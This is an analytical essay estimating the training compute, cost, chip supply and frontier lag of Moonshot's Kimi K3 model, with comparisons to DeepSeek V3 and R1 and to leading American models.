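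According to Moonshot's own measurements in the K3 technical report, these changes and better training data together make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. The two models came out a year apart, so the gain is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year for pretraining and below Amodei's 4x for all costs. If Moonshot's number is right, its methods improved at about the usual pace for the field.

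### Moonshot's case for a larger model

Moonshot could have used a 2.5x multiplier to train another K2 with 40 percent of the compute. Its researchers argued for scaling up pretraining instead, because they blamed its neglect for the widening gap to the frontier. In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling relays another reason to scale up, which is that most open models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters and would end up much alike if everyone applied increasingly similar methods at that size.

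The report contrasts this with DeepSeek's approach. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, and its designers concentrated on processing long texts efficiently. K3 uses 104 billion per token, over twice as many as V4 Pro and about three times as many as K2.

Moonshot, a follower, made the decision Amodei predicted. It used a real efficiency gain, along with a lot of extra compute, to build a stronger model.

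### How much compute K3 took

Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much text it trained K3 on, and Nvidia's page for the model lists the amount as undisclosed. But the number of active parameters is public, so we can estimate the training compute under several assumptions about the amount of text. Like the example at the start of the report, the costs below assume that chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour.

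| Assumption about training text | Tokens | Training compute | Cost of the run | Time on 20,000 H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as K2 | 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $22 million | 23 days |
| Twice as much as K2 | 31 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $44 million | 45 days |
| Text grew as fast as active parameters | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $70 million | 72 days |

The middle row is the most plausible. Moonshot had already trained K2's successor, K2.5, on about 15 trillion further tokens, so it had at least that much more text available. The last row follows the Chinchilla rule. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* thought Moonshot had very likely used more text than was optimal for the model's size, which would favour the rows with more compute, but the commenter assumed only 65 billion active parameters.

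A reasonable estimate is therefore 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning, for which there is no good public number. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, K3 took about six times as much compute as K2, but only 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which is a year older. The cost is less certain than the compute. Denain and Wu's full ranges for speed and rent give a cost between $12 million and about $170 million.

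These estimates suggest that more than half of the improvement over K2 came from scale. If compute grew by a factor of 3.2 to 10 and methods contributed a factor of 2.5, compute accounts for 56 to 72 percent of the growth in effective pretraining compute on a log scale. That is similar to the share Ho and colleagues found for the whole field.

### Was it cheap?

Even $170 million would be little next to what the leading American companies spend. But Moonshot needed far more hardware than the few thousand chips DeepSeek used for V3. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips rented from Alibaba, according to The Next Web. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, the strongest of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but didn't deny renting chips to Moonshot, and wouldn't say which chips it had supplied.

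The estimate depends on the type of GPU. If the GPUs were H100s or H800s, the last column of the table would hardly change, because these compute as fast as H200s. If they were H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under export controls, the middle case would take ten months, because H20s are only about a seventh as fast. Moonshot has some H20s, since it used them to run a few of its published tests.

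Moonshot may have had newer chips as well. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused it of distilling Fable 5, also said it had illegally acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it had a way to use Blackwells in Southeast Asia. The source didn't specify whether Moonshot rented the chips there, which is generally legal, or bought them, which would break American rules.

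At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost about $175 million for six months. Anthropic spent about 50 times that on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The actual gap between the two companies is smaller, because the cluster was only part of Moonshot's capacity. Nathan Lambert, who visited Moonshot, recalls in Interconnects that its researchers were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s to work with.

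Demand for K3 exposed the shortage within days, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones. K3 is also expensive to host, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerator chips working together.

K3's price reflects this. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 40 percent less than Opus 4.8. R1 offered a much larger discount, at less than a twentieth of o1's price. Price per token isn't the whole cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. On BrowseComp, K3 cost $2.03 per task, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter ArXivIQ's summary of the technical report. But on a word puzzle test, it cost more to run than Fable 5.

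Lambert still considers Chinese developers much more efficient with money than American ones, and K3 is good evidence for that. He ranked it above the best public models from Google, Meta and SpaceX, all of which had far more resources. Bloomberg also found disappointment inside Alibaba that a rival with access to similar chips had beaten its Qwen models. But Lambert attributes much of the Chinese developers' efficiency to their aim of catching up, which he thinks is cheaper than trying to invent the next big method.

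### Weeks or months

Estimates of K3's lag ranged from weeks to half a year or more.

| Source | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk, relayed by Flanders-China | Weeks | K3's overall performance |
| Lambert | 3 to 5 months | Moonshot's results and outside rankings |
| scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index |
| Mowshowitz | At least 4 months, probably about 6 | Many tests and early users' reports |
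| UK AISI and CAISI | No figure in months | Hacking tests only |

K3's lag behind the public frontier was indeed "weeks" on Artificial Analysis' index. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so the frontier had passed K3's level five to seven weeks before K3's release.

This depends on counting only models that anyone could use. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model that K3 didn't match. If restricted models count, the lag was at least about 100 days, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3*. He also thinks K3 did better on tests than in practice, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort.

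Mowshowitz thinks K3's pretraining was further behind than its later training. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who estimated that the pretraining was about eight months behind. He also cites Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and had the impression that K3 was about as good at programming as the best public models of early 2026. Ball's employer competes with Moonshot, but his estimate is close to that of Lambert, who builds and supports open models.

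*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the largest gap. The two government institutes gave models 41 security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and asked them to build working attacks. The most capable American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 gained it in none. In a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps of an attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best models finished it in 6 or 7.

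The institutes ran only a few tests because K3 was difficult to host. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would get less help than the testers did. K3 may also be unusually weak at hacking. Mowshowitz mentions a hypothesis that developers can't teach their models hacking from American models' outputs, because the American models refuse to do it. If so, copying helps least with abilities that the leading developers choose to restrict.

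The best-supported estimate puts K3's general ability four to six months behind the frontier. This range fits the evidence from Epoch AI's index and from users, and only the claim of "weeks" falls well outside it. In the spring, CAISI found a longer lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it used different tests.

### Autumn 2026

K3 stayed close to the leading models for about three months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points in July to 12 by late October, though new tests in the index may account for part of the increase.

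scaling01 had suspected in July that the leaders were holding back better models, and guessed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training. R1 had likewise matched o1 only after OpenAI had announced o3. In both cases, some of the apparent catching up depended on when the leaders chose to release.

Moonshot soon narrowed the gap to 3 points again with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 23 October. scaling01 had extended Moonshot's own trend on Epoch AI's index and expected the company to match Mythos Preview around 23 December, with a 90 percent confidence range beginning on 7 November. K3.1 Pro, which seems to have matched Mythos Preview, came out about two weeks before that range began.

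By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the newest closed models. So each of Moonshot's near-matches lasted between six weeks and three months. To keep coming close, the company has had to keep releasing better models, as the leaders do.

### The cost of a near-match in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's training costs are public, but K3's have to be estimated, so any comparison is rough. The table uses the middle estimate for K3, followed in brackets by the range that different assumptions about training text produce.

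| | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2025 | July 2026 |
| Pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP (1.0 to 3.1) |
| Final training at $2 per chip-hour | $5.9 million | $44 million ($22–70 million) |
| Chips | 2,048 | 20,000 reported |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.20 | $15 |
| Lag on Raschka's measure | 130 days | 95 days |

(DeepSeek's release date is that of R1, and its cost includes R1's reinforcement learning. K3's cost covers pretraining only.)

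On these figures, the final training run for a model that nearly matched the frontier cost about seven times as much in July 2026 as in January 2025, or four to twelve times as much with the other amounts of training text. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, or 6.5-fold over the same 18 months. The cost of following the frontier therefore seems to have risen about as fast as the cost of reaching it. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed to reproduce V3 fell to about a fifth over that period.

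The omitted costs probably widen the difference. R1's later training took only 5 percent of DeepSeek's total. For K3, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three kinds of work and three levels of effort, and then combined them into one model. It also created 51.2 million small virtual machines for training and testing so that the model could practise long tasks. Later training probably cost more for K3 than it had at the crossover point of early 2025.

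Two cases can't establish a trend, particularly when one of the costs is a guess. Both are also unusual, chosen because they attracted attention. Mowshowitz lists ten other releases between R1 and K3, nine of them Chinese, that might have attracted similar attention. One was K2 Thinking, whose final run probably cost about $9 million. Comparing only that model with DeepSeek's would suggest that costs had barely risen by November 2025, although K2 Thinking was also further behind on Epoch AI's index than K3.

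K3 may have cost more than was needed to nearly match the frontier, since Moonshot could raise the money and might have trained a larger model than necessary. In June 2026, a month before K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within 3.4 months of an OpenAI model on Artificial Analysis' index. If Z.ai spent much less than Moonshot to get there, the cost of following closely has risen more slowly than the comparison between DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests.
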